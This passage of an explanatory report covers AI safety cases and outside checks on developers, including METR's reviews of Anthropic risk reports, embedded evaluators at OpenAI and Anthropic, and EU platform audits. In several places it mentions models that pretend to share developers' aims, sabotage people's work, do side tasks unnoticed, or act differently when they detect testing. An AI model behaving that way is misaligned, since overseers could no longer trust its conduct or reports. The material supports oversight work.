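Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that published work on AI safety cases starts too late. It mostly begins with a finished model and argues that the model is safe to deploy because tests found no serious problem. In aviation, engineers make a safety case from the first design decisions until the aircraft leaves service. An aircraft's safety depends on choices made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument into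 separate cases for separate stages, since decisions in one stage affect the others. Their paper predates OpenAI's proposal, but the objection applies to guidelines that cover reinforcement learning alone.

Feakins and colleagues also question how developers choose hazards. Some of the work counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and so leaves out the psychological harm that a flattering chatbot can do. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes such a threshold, and who decides. Their worked example has a top goal of avoiding catastrophic impact and examines two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control.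 They present the two dangers as illustrations, and a company that published a case covering only those two would leave the same kind of gap as the programming agent's case.

Some AI researchers would rather drop safety cases. Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues read British defence rules from 1997 as requiring only one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues reply that the defence ministry requires safety work throughout a system's life, and that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk from the start. On this view, Greenblatt's complaint is a fair criticism of safety cases done badly.

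The reply is convincing about the method but less so about companies. In industries that have used safety cases for decades, regulations and standards support them. Offshore operators in Britain, for example, must produce one by law. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI has few such standards yet. The dissents and vetoes in OpenAI's proposal partly make up for this, because they give somebody the task of arguing the other side, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

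One suggestion is to pair each safety case with a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues answer that Britain's defence ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a company with no regulator to satisfy may need a written opposing argument more than a defence contractor does.

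A safety case for training should also state what standard of risk it applies, because the same evidence could satisfy one standard and fail another. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complained that OpenAI assumed its training "must" occur and that it would try to minimise incidents, while other businesses expect a guarantee that nobody will interfere with them. British safety regulation accepts some remaining risk, but requires whoever owns the risk to reduce it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Thezvi would tolerate some expected interference if the possible damage were bounded and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage were unbounded.

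Long (2026), from the same York research community, raises a different doubt in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, arguing that it is unclear how to apply the established methods to highly capable AI, or whether they would work. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe in a defined environment and for its intended use, but a general-purpose agent has no narrow environment to define, and people will misuse it. Long concludes that these are unsolved scientific problems about how capable agents behave. That is a reason to state a safety case's assumptions more openly and to trust it less, though a developer still has to decide whether to start the next training run.

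InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for common rules under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and OpenAI's hundredfold result shows that even a single model's capability can vary with its configuration. The proposal does not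 specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

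## How outsiders check a published analysis

The people who could veto a training run under OpenAI's safety-case proposal all work for OpenAI. Everyone else has to judge a developer's reasoning from what it publishes, unless the developer or the law lets them see more. Outsiders can score the published document against a checklist, review it with access to the evidence behind it, or carry out a legally required audit.

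### Scoring the document

Anyone can grade a system card once there is a standard for what it should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and set 28 criteria in six groups.

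| Group | Examples of what a company should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques the testers used |
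| The model's results | Average or best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How human experts scored and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreements |

At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. The last group covers both the tests and internal review. Under a similar standard for a chatbot's manner, OpenAI would have had to report that some testers found its April 2025 update to GPT-4o slightly off.

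Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the standard to score three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, and all three met to settle disagreements. They then sent the results to the companies for comment.

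For any single test, Google's report met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even partly, and Anthropic's met no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory procedures, but 8 of 22 for its long questions on biological threats. A report combining the best practices of all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or named evidence that would overturn its conclusions. The European code now has companies give the AI Office random samples from each test, but the public doesn't see them.

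Two of the omissions would probably have misled a reader. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which looks like no progress, but that version required only one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

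STREAM scores measure how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. A company could therefore earn full marks for describing a useless test, but a full description lets readers see that the test is useless. For example, because Anthropic published the control group's score in its uplift trial for Opus 4, readers can work out that the trial could never have reached its own upper threshold. More serious limitations are that the first version of STREAM leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, and that a simple count gives the same weight to omitting the number of test questions as to failing to state what would show the conclusion to be wrong. The scorers also helped to write the standard, and they concede that some of their judgements were subjective.

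Companies can object that full reporting would help people build weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They also provide a three-page template for staff with little time before a launch.

A score also doesn't reflect when the document appeared. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published its first model card about three weeks later, so outsiders had nothing to score until then. Reed and colleagues date the report they scored to 27 June, about three months after the release. The "experimental" label doesn't change the hazard, because someone who could misuse the model in June could have misused it in March. Before scoring a report, a reader should compare its date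 with the first day that anyone outside the company had access.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An outsider with access to a company's evidence can check whether the company's summary matches it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI doing research by itself could speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI.

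METR reports in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic gave it an unpublished supplement containing an internal review, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

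The survey mattered most, because the model had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. Sixteen employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR had several objections:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and 40% is not a very low risk.
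- The title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question sat in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, which might have made them feel pressure to sound less worried.
- One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
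- AI could greatly accelerate research while people still set its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

A reader of only the public documents could have raised the last objection and learned from the system card that five people had changed their answers. The fourth objection depended on what Anthropic told METR privately. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and wrote a second version of its review to allow for the correction.

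METR could not check everything. It received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, although nothing in the summaries suggested strong pressure. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so its automation would give early warning about the rest. METR thought this was likely but did not investigate it closely, because it lacked expertise in weapons and hacking.

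METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests had found that the model fell short, and because nobody had credibly reported after the model's release that it was automating a key field.

This second reason could not have existed before launch. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, about three months after the model went on sale. A reviewer who had to decide before the release would have had little more than the evidence METR found inadequate, plus any tests of their own. Starting the review earlier could shorten the delay for developers, who may object that they can't hold back every model for nine weeks. For example, a company can share its survey questions with the reviewer before it asks its staff to answer them.

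An outside reviewer can see confidential material and tell the public whether it matters, which bears on the objection about secrecy. METR did this in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version. METR judged that publishing any of them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought part of one passage could be public.

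Private access also makes a review harder for the public to check. METR dropped or downgraded some criticisms after receiving answers from Anthropic that the public could not read, so readers have to trust METR on those points. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had flawed methods and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR disagreed with Anthropic most about the company's tests for hidden bad intentions, which are weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

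Under the agreement for the review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text, but METR wanted future agreements to let companies only redact. There may also be no outside review at all. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested one for the company's August 2026 report and had not done so.

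### What became of the pledges to embed evaluators

An evaluator who arrives just before a launch sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot measure dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

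Anthropic has nearly kept its promise with one evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic said on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

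UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

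| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
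| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce has less access than Altman promised. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

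OpenAI also restricts the assessors' conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the criticism and OpenAI's reply.

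The agreements do let assessors disclose limits on their work. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that affects its conclusions. Transluce will list which of its requests OpenAI refused, and will send its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from its 2025 review of the company's gpt-oss tests.

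thezvi thinks the four pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies agreed to independent assessments, but not Altman's own pledge. Neither the accord nor the pledges are law. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months into March at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge what the assessors find. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when deciding what to build.

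### Audits that the law requires

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination on 27 ways of reducing the largest risks from general-purpose AI. Three stood out: outside audits of models before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and sharing reports of safety incidents and security information. The survey recorded which measures the experts expected to work and thought feasible, not what audits had achieved.

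The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet their duties under the Act. The 2026 audits, which Scott and Jahangir surveyed, are the closest existing example of what a legal audit of an AI developer might look like.

An audit of the Chinese marketplace AliExpress shows why auditors are useful. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal, dangerous and apparently fake goods were good enough. Because AliExpress had to show that the safeguards worked, FTI could reach this finding without proving that they failed. Under a similar rule, X would have had to support its claim that its controls made child sexual abuse material a low risk.

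Auditors did not assess many of the most disputed matters. KPMG, which audits TikTok, said it could not assess the platform's protection of minors, transparency duties or tools for reporting illegal content because regulators were investigating them. Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the online shop Shein for the same reason, saying it could not get all the relevant information about the confidential proceedings.

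The auditors have a point, since a regulator with legal powers may hold evidence they have never seen. But they could still report what their own evidence showed and state that it was incomplete, as METR did. Currently, the public learns least about the areas where a regulator already suspects a problem. This gap can also last a long time. For example, the Commission's investigation of X has been open since December 2023.

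An unfavourable audit doesn't force a platform to change. The auditor FTI judged for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. The company had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only a regulator or a court can impose a penalty.

Comparing reports from different years is also getting harder. Meta merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram into one, with 45% fewer pages, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Shein and others also changed their measures. A developer could make similar changes to its system cards, so an auditor should ask for each new result on the old scale as well.

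### Who pays, and how much an audit is worth

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one next year, so the auditor has a reason not to upset it. FTI's findings against AliExpress and Pornhub show that a paid auditor can still be blunt. Other business between the two firms may be a bigger problem, because the auditor could then lose more than its audit fee over a harsh report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

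Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture falls short of that standard. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic named Accenture as its partner for testing models and safeguards, and said that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

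An assessor that refuses payment, as Transluce has, avoids the most direct conflict of interest. But the developer still controls access, and a non-profit needs donors who will fund the work year after year. A firm that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses also has a conflict, even if the assessment is free. OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises this problem because, according to a press report that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

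Audits also vary in how much confidence they justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show these differences. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system within a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

METR's review of one section of the February report would probably rank low on such a scale, because Anthropic chose what to share and METR saw summaries of some of the evidence. METR's team inside Anthropic could support a higher level if it stays and can check records for itself. A developer that writes only that outsiders have "independently assessed" its model could mean either kind of review.
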